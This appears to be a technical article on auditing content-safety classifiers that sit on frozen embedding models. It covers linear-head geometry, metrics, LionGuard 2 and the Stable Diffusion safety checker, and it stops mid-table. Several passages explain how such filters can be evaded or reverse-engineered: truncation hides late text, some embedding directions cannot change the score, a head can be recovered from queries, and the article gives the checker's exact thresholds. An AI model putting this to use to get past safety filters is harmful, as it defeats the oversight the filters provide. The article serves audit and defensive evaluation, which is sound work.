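# Auditing Safety Classifiers Built on Frozen Embedding Models

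## How a classifier on a frozen embedding works and how it is tested

A safety classifier is a program that scores content for harm, so that a platform can block the content, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and images, and companies that operate AI chatbots use them to filter what users type and what the language model writes back. Many of these classifiers have two parts. The first is the encoder, a large neural network that its makers have already trained on general data. It turns any text or image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The second is the head, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to turn the embedding into a harm score. The encoder is frozen, which means that its weights do not change while the head learns.

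A classifier on a frozen embedding takes little compute to train and is often accurate, but it divides responsibility for each decision awkwardly. The people who build the filter choose the labels and train the head. Somebody else usually built the encoder, for other purposes, and the encoder determines which differences between inputs the embedding preserves. An audit, meaning a structured test of whether a system does what its operator claims, has to cover both parts.

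### From input to score

Write x for the input and f for the encoder. The embedding is z = f(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is typically in the hundreds or thousands. In the simplest case the head consists of d weights, written w, and one further number b, and it computes

p = sigmoid(w·z + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The dot product w·z multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If p exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5, the system flags the input. Training adjusts w and b until the unsafe examples tend to score high and the safe ones low.

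A two-dimensional example shows that a large change in the embedding can leave the score unchanged. Let w = (2, −1), b = −1 and the threshold be 0.5. Message A has the embedding (1.5, 0.5), so w·z + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p = 0.82, and the system flags it. Message B, at (0.5, 1.0), gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and p = 0.27, so it passes. Message C, at (2.5, 2.5), gives 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it has the same score as A, although it is twice as far from A as B is (2.24 against 1.12).

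The reason is that the step from A to C is the vector (1, 2), and w·(1, 2) = 2 − 2 = 0. Any embedding splits into a part along w and a remainder r at right angles to it:

z = (w·z / ‖w‖²) w + r, with w·r = 0.

Substituting this into the formula for p eliminates r, so a linear head responds only to an input's position along the direction of w. If the embedding has 3,072 numbers, it can change in 3,071 independent directions without affecting the score. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) gives the corresponding result for heads with several outputs. Adding a vector from the head's "invisible subspace" leaves every class probability unchanged, even when the new embedding is far from the original.

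This matters for auditing because the training data often leave w loosely determined. In directions where the training examples hardly vary, many values of w fit them about equally well, and the resulting heads can disagree about inputs that do vary in those directions. This probably partly explains a result in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), where heads were retrained several times on the same frozen embeddings and then tested for how their predictions responded to altered inputs. On IMDB film reviews embedded with BERT, the retrained heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates on these counterfactual tests varied by 0.33. The variation was much smaller for other combinations of data and encoder.

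### What no head can recover

The other limit applies to every head, linear or not. If the encoder f gives two inputs x and x′ the same embedding, any head h gives them the same score, h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)), because it computes the score from the embedding alone. If one input is safe and the other unsafe, the head classifies exactly one of them correctly, however it was trained.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs like this for models that take both images and text. Such models first shrink an image to a standard size, using integer arithmetic that turns some nonzero changes into zero. The researchers hid a label-changing pattern inside those changes, producing two images that have opposite correct answers but reach the model as bit-identical data. Any classifier's accuracy on such a pair is exactly one half. Of the 20 preprocessing configurations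 they checked, 17 allowed this construction. They also give a ceiling of 1 − κ/2 for balanced accuracy on the test pairs, where κ is the fraction of pairs that collide in this way. If one pair in ten collides, the ceiling is 95%.

Text embeddings can also miss part of the input, because encoders accept only a limited length. *Computing Embeddings*, part of the documentation for the common embedding library Sentence Transformers, explains that the library cuts longer texts to the model's maximum length. A common maximum is 512 tokens, or roughly 300 to 400 English words, but it can be lower. The model card of the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as quoted in luciancap001's *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, gives a default cut at 256 word pieces. Two messages that differ only after the cut get the same embedding, so no head can detect a threat in the last paragraph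 of a long message if that paragraph is cut.

Exact collisions look rare except when the input is truncated. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) searched several language models for distinct prompts that produce the same internal state at the last token, and found none at any layer. An embedding model may pool its states differently, so this result applies only by analogy. Cakiroglu and colleagues also prove a converse, that if two inputs reach the classifier as even slightly different data, some classifier can tell them apart perfectly. But ten thousand labels may not be enough to learn that classifier. When people say that an encoder "misses" sarcasm or a local slur, they usually mean that the difference is present but too faint, or too mixed up with other differences, for a small head to learn from the available examples.

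### Kinds of head

The linear head above is the most common starting point. A multilayer head puts one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the score, so its response to one feature can depend on another. It can draw curved boundaries, but it has more parameters to fit and is harder to interpret. A nearest-neighbour head stores labelled examples and classifies a new input by a vote among the closest ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system of roughly this kind, which applies a thresholded vote to 16 cases represented by Qwen3 embeddings and has no trained classifier.

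A centroid head averages the embeddings of the unsafe and safe examples separately, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. With Euclidean distance, this is a linear head. If μ₁ is the unsafe average and μ₀ is the safe one, the squared distance from an embedding z to μ₀ minus its squared distance to μ₁ is 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·z plus a constant, so the weight vector w points from the safe average to the unsafe one.

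A related design, the probe, applies the same mathematics to the internal activations of a generative language model instead of the output of a separate encoder.

### Why builders choose this design

Developers freeze the encoder mainly to save money and labelled data. The encoder has already learned to place similar texts near each other, so they only have to train the head, which has far fewer parameters than the whole network. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot for the Singapore government's text filter of the same name. Training heads on frozen OpenAI embeddings took about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter guard model Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU. A platform can also use one encoder with many heads. For example, it can compute a text's embedding once and score it for hate, self-harm and fraud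 with three heads, each of which adds very little computation.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the large network itself. It can separate inputs that the encoder had given nearly identical embeddings, which no linear head on frozen embeddings can do reliably. It requires more computation and usually more labels, and the builder has to maintain a separate large model for each task.

The other alternative is to give a language model the written policy and ask it to judge the content. Changing the policy then requires rewording it but not retraining the model. OpenAI (2025) describes two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in a paper on how well they perform. According to the paper, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and the models' reasoning is slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI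 uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model examines, so the reasoning model, though the better judge, may never examine content that those classifiers miss.

A classifier on plain word statistics needs even less compute than one on embeddings. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) places both among filters that run without a GPU, but it found the word-statistics kind brittle on unfamiliar data, which is the main reason to use an encoder instead. Probes also add little compute, because the language model already computes the activations they use. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found probes competitive with separate text monitors while adding much less compute.

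### Measuring the errors

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, and a filter with its threshold at 0.5 produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, the share of unsafe items that the filter flags, is 80/100 = 80%. The false positive rate, the share of safe items that it flags, is 45/900 = 5%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, is 80/125 = 64%. Many moderation studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.71 here. Accuracy is 93.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a filter that never flags anything would score 90%.

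Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on how common unsafe items are in the test set. For example, a filter might catch 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. On 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 45, so its precision is 64%. On 100,000 messages, again with 100 unsafe, it still catches 80 but wrongly flags 4,995, and its precision falls below 2%. Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does, so their results often need a large correction to reflect performance on that traffic.

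AUC measures a classifier's performance without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three unsafe items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the unsafe item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a filter can have an AUC of 1.0 and still catch nothing at its configured threshold. This happens, for example, if every unsafe item scores 0.4, every safe one scores 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5.

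A filter is well calibrated if its scores match how often items are unsafe, so that about 80% of the items it scores at about 0.8 are unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on model responses, and the models were mostly overconfident. These were fine-tuned language models from 2024, so the figures do not transfer directly to classifiers on frozen embeddings.

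A head trained on balanced data can be poorly calibrated for real traffic, because it overstates the risk when unsafe messages are rarer there. Message A scored 0.82, which is odds of about 4.5 to 1 that it is unsafe. Suppose that score was right for training data in which half the items were unsafe, but only one message in a thousand is unsafe in real traffic. The odds must then be divided by 999, which makes the chance that A is unsafe about 0.45%.

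A probe's performance figure also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change how good the probe looks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, compared probes with several other detectors on requests that they had framed as evaluations. The probe's AUC was 0.40 higher than that of a simple pattern-matcher that looks for refusal phrases. Compared with the best single safety model for each task, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, the probe's AUC was 0.018 higher for spotting harmful requests and 0.010 lower for predicting harmful responses.

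### Decoding a property and detecting harm

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a property is decodable, meaning that some head can recover the label from the embedding. But the head may rely on something that merely accompanies the property, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Low accuracy does not prove that the property is absent either, since the head may be too simple or there may be too little data. One partial safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels and trains the same kind of head on them. If the head does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the embedding. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a researcher has to name the property in advance, so this method finds only the confounds that somebody thought to look for.

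Decodability also does not show that a deployed filter uses the property. In the two-dimensional example, a head with weights (1, 2) separates A from C easily, while the deployed head with weights (2, −1) gives them the same score. If a property shifts embeddings by a vector u, the deployed head's total before the sigmoid changes by w·u, which may be zero, large, or of the wrong sign. An auditor who trains a new head and finds dialect or religion in the embedding has therefore found only a risk of unequal treatment. To establish that unequal treatment occurs, the auditor needs to test the deployed head, ideally with a causal test that involves altering the property and recording the change in score.

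With safety filters, the more common mistake is to assume that a probe has detected harm because it can predict a benchmark's labels. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% within a dataset but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other collections. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so it missed nearly all of them. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes within the original datasets, mostly above 95%. The benchmark therefore could not have distinguished a probe that recognised harm from one that recognised vocabulary, although this comparison alone does not prove that the probes were counting words.

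The same researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in a different style, most of the false alarms disappeared.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction-like phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. This is hard to dispute for the probes they trained, but it is less clear that the activations are at fault. The training data had malicious requests in one style and harmless text in another, so training did not penalise a probe for learning the style. A probe trained on data that includes harmless requests in the same phrasing may be able to detect harm from the same activations.

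A head that recognises harmful requests may still measure the wrong thing for its purpose. In an example from Li and colleagues, a Llama model refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe they had trained on the harmfulness of requests scored the exchange 0.998, while another, trained to predict unsafe responses, scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct, but an operator screening users' requests needs the first, while one checking whether the model is about to respond unsafely needs the second.

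### What an auditor can see

How much of this an outsider can check depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access: black-box (queries and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information, such as embeddings), white-box (all internals, including weights) and outside-the-box (training data, documentation and other context). For a head on a frozen encoder, three levels matter in practice.

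An auditor who can only query a classifier can still measure its recall and false positive rate on her own test set, compare groups, and submit matched pairs like the bomb and bread requests. For some purposes, query access is nearly enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers to estimate the gap between average predictions for two groups. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. But an auditor can't use queries alone to explain a failure or to rule out failures that nobody thought to test for. If the filter is inside a chatbot, she may not know whether a refusal came from the filter or the model.

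An auditor who relies on queries must also trust the operator to return the classifier's real answers. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues had the operator sometimes return the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Detection improved once the auditor could see raw scores and internal layers.

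An auditor with access to embeddings can examine the encoder separately from the head. She can measure how far apart it places a slur and its harmless homonym, check where truncation begins, and train her own heads to learn what information can be decoded from the embeddings. If the deployed head is linear and the operator returns p itself, each query gives her one linear equation in the unknown w and b. For a 3,072-number embedding, 3,073 suitably varied queries recover the head, up to rounding. If the operator returns only a verdict, she can still approximate the boundary, but with more effort.

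An auditor who has the weights and training data can answer most of the remaining questions. With the weights of a linear head, she can compute w·u for any property she can measure and search directly for inputs that evade the filter. The training data can show why the head learned what it did. In some of their own earlier tests, Li and colleagues found that item numbers in the prompts correlated with the label and that the same underlying requests appeared in both the training and test sets, neither of which the scores could have revealed.

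*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most capable AI systems rarely if ever receive training data or model internals. Developers can share more of a filter built on frozen embeddings, because the classifier head is small and reveals little about the encoder. Tan and colleagues published the weights of LionGuard 2's classifier and part of its training data. The encoder belongs to OpenAI, and outsiders can buy its embeddings but cannot inspect its weights.

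## LionGuard 2, the Singapore government's text filter

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard 2 with researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Public-sector developers use it through AI Guardian, GovTech's platform for adding safety checks to applications. The filter can screen users' messages and a chatbot's replies.

Everyday writing in Singapore mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often within one sentence, and uses a lot of local slang. Singaporeans call this mixture Singlish, and filters designed for standard English often miss abuse written in it. The first LionGuard filter used an English-language encoder with a linear head, according to its model card. Foo and Khoo reported in *LionGuard* that this filter beat widely used commercial services by at least 14% at separating safe from unsafe Singlish text. LionGuard 2 replaces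 both the encoder and the head, and adds Chinese, Malay and, to a limited extent, Tamil.

### From embedding to scores

The encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers for each text. The trainable part is a small network with two shared layers, which reduce the embedding to 256 numbers and then to 128. Seven heads take those 128 numbers as input. Six score one category each (hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct), and the seventh gives an overall safe/unsafe score. Tan and colleagues trained all seven together. The network has about 850,000 parameters and takes up 3.2 MB. On one processor it handles roughly 15,000 tokens per second, compared with 250 for the call to OpenAI, so the encoder accounts for over 98% of the running time.

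This network is not linear, but like a linear head, it discards most of the embedding. Its first layer computes 256 weighted sums of the embedding's 3,072 numbers, so changes along at least 2,816 independent directions cannot affect any of the seven scores. Anyone can compute these directions because the weights are public.

### Two severity levels per category

Hateful content, self-harm, sexual content and misconduct each have two levels, while insults and violence have one. For hateful content, level 1 is discriminatory remarks and level 2 is hate speech, meaning calls for harm against a protected group. For self-harm, level 1 is suicidal thoughts and level 2 is an attempt.

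Let y be a text's severity in some category: 0 for safe, 1 or 2 for the two levels. The head for that category has two outputs,

p₁ = P(y > 0) and p₂ = P(y > 1).

The training targets for (p₁, p₂) are (0, 0) for a safe text, (1, 0) for a level 1 text and (1, 1) for a level 2 text. Each level 2 example therefore pushes both outputs up, and no example has the target (0, 1), so the head learns that a level 2 breach is also a level 1 breach. Statisticians call such outputs ordinal because the classes have an order.

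The probabilities are consistent only if p₂ does not exceed p₁. Tan and colleagues state this constraint, but two separate sigmoid outputs do not enforce it, and an unusual text might get p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.6. The released model then replaces both scores with their average, 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 it no longer flags the text at level 2. The overall head could still flag the text, but an operator who relies on the category scores would miss the more serious warning.

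Other designs guarantee that p₂ never exceeds p₁. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019) gives both outputs the same weights but different constants, so that p₁ = sigmoid(s + b₁) and p₂ = sigmoid(s + b₂), with b₁ ≥ b₂. This puts both levels on one scale, which may not suit hate speech if a call for violence differs in kind from a nasty stereotype. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) avoids that restriction. Its second output estimates q, the chance of level 2 given at least level 1, and p₂ = p₁ × q. Because q is at most 1, p₂ cannot exceed p₁. For example, if p₁ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, then p₂ = 0.3.

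### What the labels teach

The training set has 26,207 texts, of which about 13% are unsafe. Singaporean forums and Reddit communities supplied 20,333 comments. GPT-4o-mini rewrote some of these comments as chatbot requests, which added 2,098 texts. The remaining 3,776 came from public English datasets. Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear almost only where Singlish writers mix them in, so any ability LionGuard 2 has to classify messages written wholly in Malay comes mainly from the encoder.

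Tan and colleagues used three language models to label every text: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the six models they tested, these three agreed best with six human annotators. The researchers discarded texts on which the three models disagreed. This worked better than majority voting, though it presumably removed many of the borderline cases that a filter also has to classify.

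An auditor should know how the labelling instructions define some categories before judging any score. The instructions follow a list of traits protected in Singapore that omits sexuality, so an attack on gay people counts as an insult rather than hateful content. The first LionGuard included sexual orientation in its definition of hate. The instructions also class strong swearing aimed at nobody as level 1 misconduct, for example in a complaint about a long queue. Flagging that complaint is correct under these labels, but a service with a different policy could reasonably allow it.

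The researchers also used the encoder's embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates from the data. If the encoder gives a threat and a harmless remark almost the same embedding, this step could delete one of them, and with it some of the evidence that the encoder confuses the two.

### Choosing an encoder, and the fine-tuned alternative

Tan and colleagues trained the same network on embeddings from each of six encoders. They tested the resulting classifiers on their own held-out data and on RabakBench, which *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduced as the first open safety benchmark for Singapore's language variants. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, the classifier using OpenAI's encoder had an F1 of 88.1%, and the runner-up, using Cohere's, had 64.2%.

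The choice of OpenAI's encoder looks less clear on the held-out data, where it scored 77.0% and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 87.2%. However, the published table gives Qwen3 exactly the same Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores as Cohere's encoder, which looks like a copying error. This makes Qwen3's actual performance uncertain, which matters because GovTech could have used it instead of a closed encoder.

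Multilingual encoders are often chosen by how closely they place translations of the same sentence, but this would have misled the LionGuard 2 team. Close alignment helps little if the encoder also places harmful and harmless texts close together. Snowflake's Arctic encoder placed English sentences closest to their Malay and Tamil translations, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.74, but the classifier trained on it scored only 45.4% on Malay and 41.7% on Tamil. The classifier trained on OpenAI's encoder, which had weaker alignment, scored 78.4% and 66.6%.

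A pilot on 31,000 Singlish sentences compared frozen embeddings with a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B. They scored about the same on the internal test (82.9% for frozen embeddings, 82.1% for the fine-tuned model), but the fine-tuned model scored higher on RabakBench Singlish, 89.8% to 85.8%. Since accuracy slightly favours fine-tuning, the reason to use the frozen encoder is that it is much cheaper to train.

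Llama Guard 3 without the Singlish training scored 55.2% on the same benchmark. Local data seems to explain most of that gap of nearly 35 points, and probably much of LionGuard 2's lead over commercial services. Tan and colleagues' own network had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, compared with 45.3% when trained on public English data alone.

### Results against commercial services

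The 17 test sets are the internal one, three Singaporean benchmarks in four languages each, and four general English sets. This selection shows F1 in per cent, and a dash means the service does not support the language.

| System | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil | SGHateCheck, Tamil | SGToxicGuard, Tamil | BeaverTails, English | OpenAI's set, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
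| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | – | – | – | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 75.3 | 30.1 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 71.9 | 51.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.2 | 47.3 | 72.1 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 77.9 | 67.0 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 2 leads clearly on Singlish. It also leads on Chinese and Malay, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which RabakBench score belongs to which language. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, gives 88% for Chinese and 78% for Malay. No rival exceeds 74.0% in either language, so LionGuard 2 leads whichever way the scores are assigned. At least one other system beats it on each of the three Tamil benchmarks, and it ranks last of the seven systems on OpenAI's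 English set.

LionGuard 2 got its best English results on SimpleSafetyTests (100%) and SORRY-Bench (73.7%), beating every rival on both. These scores deserve less weight because both benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. SGToxicGuard, where LionGuard 2 scored 99.7% on Singlish, may have the same problem, since the researchers' label mapping assigns all of its tasks to hateful content.

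The category scores are much lower. On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 reached 72.6% for level 1 hateful content but only 40.0% for violence, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's service. Tan and colleagues give no level 2 scores for hate or self-harm, though they do for several rivals on the same benchmark. Those two outputs cover calls for violence against a group and suicide attempts, so an auditor would want to measure them first.

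RabakBench may also favour LionGuard 2, because the filter's four authors also wrote the benchmark and used the same harm categories for both. A commercial service with a different definition of misconduct loses points for following its own policy. The first LionGuard lost a similar lead on a new test. It beat the commercial services in its developers' evaluation but scored 58.4% on RabakBench Singlish, below all four in the table. This does not prove that the original result was wrong, because the definitions changed and the commercial services may have improved in the meantime, but it is a good reason to want a Singlish benchmark from a different team.

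### Misspelling, slang and Tamil

To test LionGuard 2 on noisy text, Tan and colleagues made five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench and added random changes of case, punctuation and spelling. LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 87.1% to 85.6%, while OpenAI Moderation's fell from 64.0% to 52.2%. This is good evidence that ordinary typing errors do little harm to LionGuard 2's accuracy, but weaker evidence that it can withstand users who try many spellings until one gets past the filter. The first LionGuard's F1 unexpectedly rose with noise, from 58.4% to 64.2%. One possible reason is that misspellings make the classifier more likely to flag any text, which would also raise false alarms on safe messages.

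The researchers then asked native speakers to write difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. Most of the 391 cases are unsafe, so accuracy is a poor guide. A filter that flagged every Malay case would be right 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% for LionGuard 2. Class-weighted F1 penalises indiscriminate flagging more, and on that measure LionGuard 2 does better than the flag-everything filter in Malay (81.4% against 76.3%) and Chinese (85.0% against 76.4%). Only 19 of the Chinese cases are safe, too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably.

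LionGuard 2 classified 44 of 108 Tamil cases correctly (40.7%), while flagging every case would have got 72 right. The paper calls this moderate performance, which overstates it. The filter's score of 66.6% on RabakBench's Tamil texts had suggested better performance, but those texts are translations, and people writing in Tamil may phrase things differently.

Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the Singlish training set did not fix the problem, and F1 on RabakBench Tamil dropped from 50.9% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini lost the toxicity in translation or misread the context. If it softened insults that kept their "unsafe" labels, the network was trained on wrong labels.

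The main evidence that LionGuard 2 handles local slang is its score on the Singlish benchmark, plus a few examples that it caught but OpenAI Moderation missed. The native speakers wrote no Singlish cases. A proper test would pair abusive and innocent uses of the same word. "Ang moh", for example, refers to a white person and is sometimes neutral. A filter that always flags it could still score well on a benchmark where the term usually appears in abuse.

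The separate overall head disagreed with the category heads on about 5% of 43,075 test texts. Usually it flagged a text that no category head had flagged. It did so for 10% of texts on Singlish RabakBench, so an operator often gets a warning with no stated reason. Tan and colleagues describe the mismatch as conservative and say that no harmful text escapes. However, for 0.7% of the test texts, about 300, a category head flagged the text and the overall head did not. Some of those flags may have been wrong, but the results do not show that no harmful text escapes.

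### Auditing with a closed encoder

An outsider with the public weights and an OpenAI account can reproduce LionGuard 2's scores on any text. She can compute how each score responds to a change in the embedding, but she cannot trace that response back to particular words, because the calculation would have to pass through OpenAI's model. To test the effect of wording, she must rewrite the message and pay for a new embedding each time. People who want to evade the filter can do the same. GovTech restricts and monitors access to its own service, but it would not see tests run outside it.

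Every published result also depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the same encoder, text-embedding-3-large. OpenAI warns customers that software built on its models may need occasional updates. In 2026 it announced by mistake that it would retire text-embedding-3-small, a smaller model in the same family. Before the company corrected itself, users described the model as critical to their products in a thread on its developer forum, *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*. Microsoft lists 15 April 2027 as the retirement date for text-embedding-3-large on its Azure cloud, but that date may not apply to LionGuard 2 because GovTech's sample code calls OpenAI directly. The public weights work only with this encoder, so if OpenAI retired it, GovTech would have to retrain and retest the network on a new one.

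GovTech Singapore's LionGuard demonstration page offers two other versions. LionGuard 2.1 uses a closed Google encoder. LionGuard 2-lite uses EmbeddingGemma-300m, which anyone can download, so an auditor can run and inspect the whole filter on her own machine. Her findings may not hold for LionGuard 2, since the texts that one encoder maps to the same embedding can differ from those that another does.

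An auditor would need some information that only GovTech can supply. The full training data are private for reasons of copyright and user privacy, and the released part is the 2,098 rewritten requests, 8% of the total. She would also need the thresholds that agencies use and a labelled sample of real traffic. Without these, outsiders cannot estimate how many innocent messages the filter blocks. Tan and colleagues compared accuracy between languages, but not between the groups of people that messages mention.

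### Two designs without a closed encoder

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot prompts that runs entirely on the operator's hardware. It uses BGE-small, a downloadable English encoder with 33 million parameters and 384-number embeddings. The researchers compared seven kinds of head. The best caught 95.9% of harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.990, and the fastest took about 38 milliseconds per prompt, nearly all of it to compute the embedding. They took the figures for rival systems from earlier publications rather than rerunning those systems. All the harmful training prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so the heads may have learned partly to tell the two collections apart.

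Reflex-Guard gives harmful requests lower scores when they are framed to look innocent. At the default threshold of 0.25, it missed all 60 such prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all of them with no false alarms, but their numbers conflict. They report that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03, but the filter's 95.2% precision at 0.25 implies that over 100 harmless prompts scored high enough to be flagged even at that threshold. Until they resolve these conflicts, lowering the threshold remains an unproven fix.

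*OmniGuard* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe on the chatbot's own language model instead of using a separate encoder. To choose a layer, it takes the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations and subtracts the average similarity between sentences that are not translations of each other. Without the subtraction, a layer that gives every sentence nearly the same activations would look perfectly aligned. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was layer 57.

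They trained the probe on 2,800 English examples and machine translations of them, covering about half of a set of 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as shifted alphabets. Average accuracy was 86.2% over the natural languages and 73.1% over the ciphers, where the model's activations for a sentence and its encoded version were much less alike. Machine-translated training data hurt LionGuard 2 but not this probe, perhaps because standard English translates more reliably than Singlish. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a developer whose chatbot runs on a closed commercial model cannot use it.

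## Image filters built on CLIP

Two influential image filters take their embeddings from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Both screen for images that are "NSFW" (not safe for work), an internet label that usually means sexual content.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one. At each step they took a batch of N image–text pairs and adjusted both networks so that the N true pairs became more similar and the N² − N false pairings less similar. Their measure was cosine similarity,

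cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After this training, a photograph of a dog usually lies nearer to the embedding of "a photo of a dog" than to that of "a photo of a cat". A developer can therefore classify images using only the names of the classes, with no labelled examples. The training text came from the web, so CLIP also learned the associations that web captions contain.

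### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Its safety checker tests each generated image for sexual content and replaces any image it flags with a black one. The developers built the checker without training a head. They used CLIP's text encoder to embed 17 words and phrases, such as "nude" and "explicit content", and stored each vector with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22. They also stored vectors for three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children.

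The released code that Hugging Face distributes, *safety checker* (2023), contains the decision rule. The image's embedding is z, a concept's vector is c, and that concept's threshold is t.

1. For each special care concept, compute cos(z, c) − t. If any result is above zero, set a = 0.01. Otherwise set a = 0.
2. For each of the 17 sexual concepts, compute the score cos(z, c) − t + a.
3. Flag the image if any of the 17 scores is above zero.

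The code rounds each result to three decimals, so an excess of less than 0.0005 does not count. The same file contains a second version of the function, for models in another file format, that does not round. The two versions can therefore classify an image differently if it lies almost exactly on a threshold.

Each of the 17 tests is a linear head on the embedding scaled to length 1. Its weights w are the concept's vector, and its constant b is −t. The checker as a whole is not linear, because any positive score blocks the image and a match with a special care concept raises all 17 scores.

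For example, a holiday photograph might show an adult in swimwear on a beach. Its similarity to "young child" is 0.205, below that concept's threshold of 0.22, and it doesn't match the other two special care concepts either. A second photograph shows the same adult with a child building a sandcastle nearby, and its similarity to "young child" is 0.231, which is above the threshold. To isolate the effect of the rule, we assume that the child's presence doesn't change the similarities to the sexual concepts, although in practice it would change them slightly. The thresholds in this example are real, and the similarities are invented.

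| Concept | Threshold | Similarity | Score, adult alone | Score, child nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.18 | 0.162 | −0.018 | −0.008 |
| nude | 0.19 | 0.178 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| naked | 0.19 | 0.183 | −0.007 | +0.003 |

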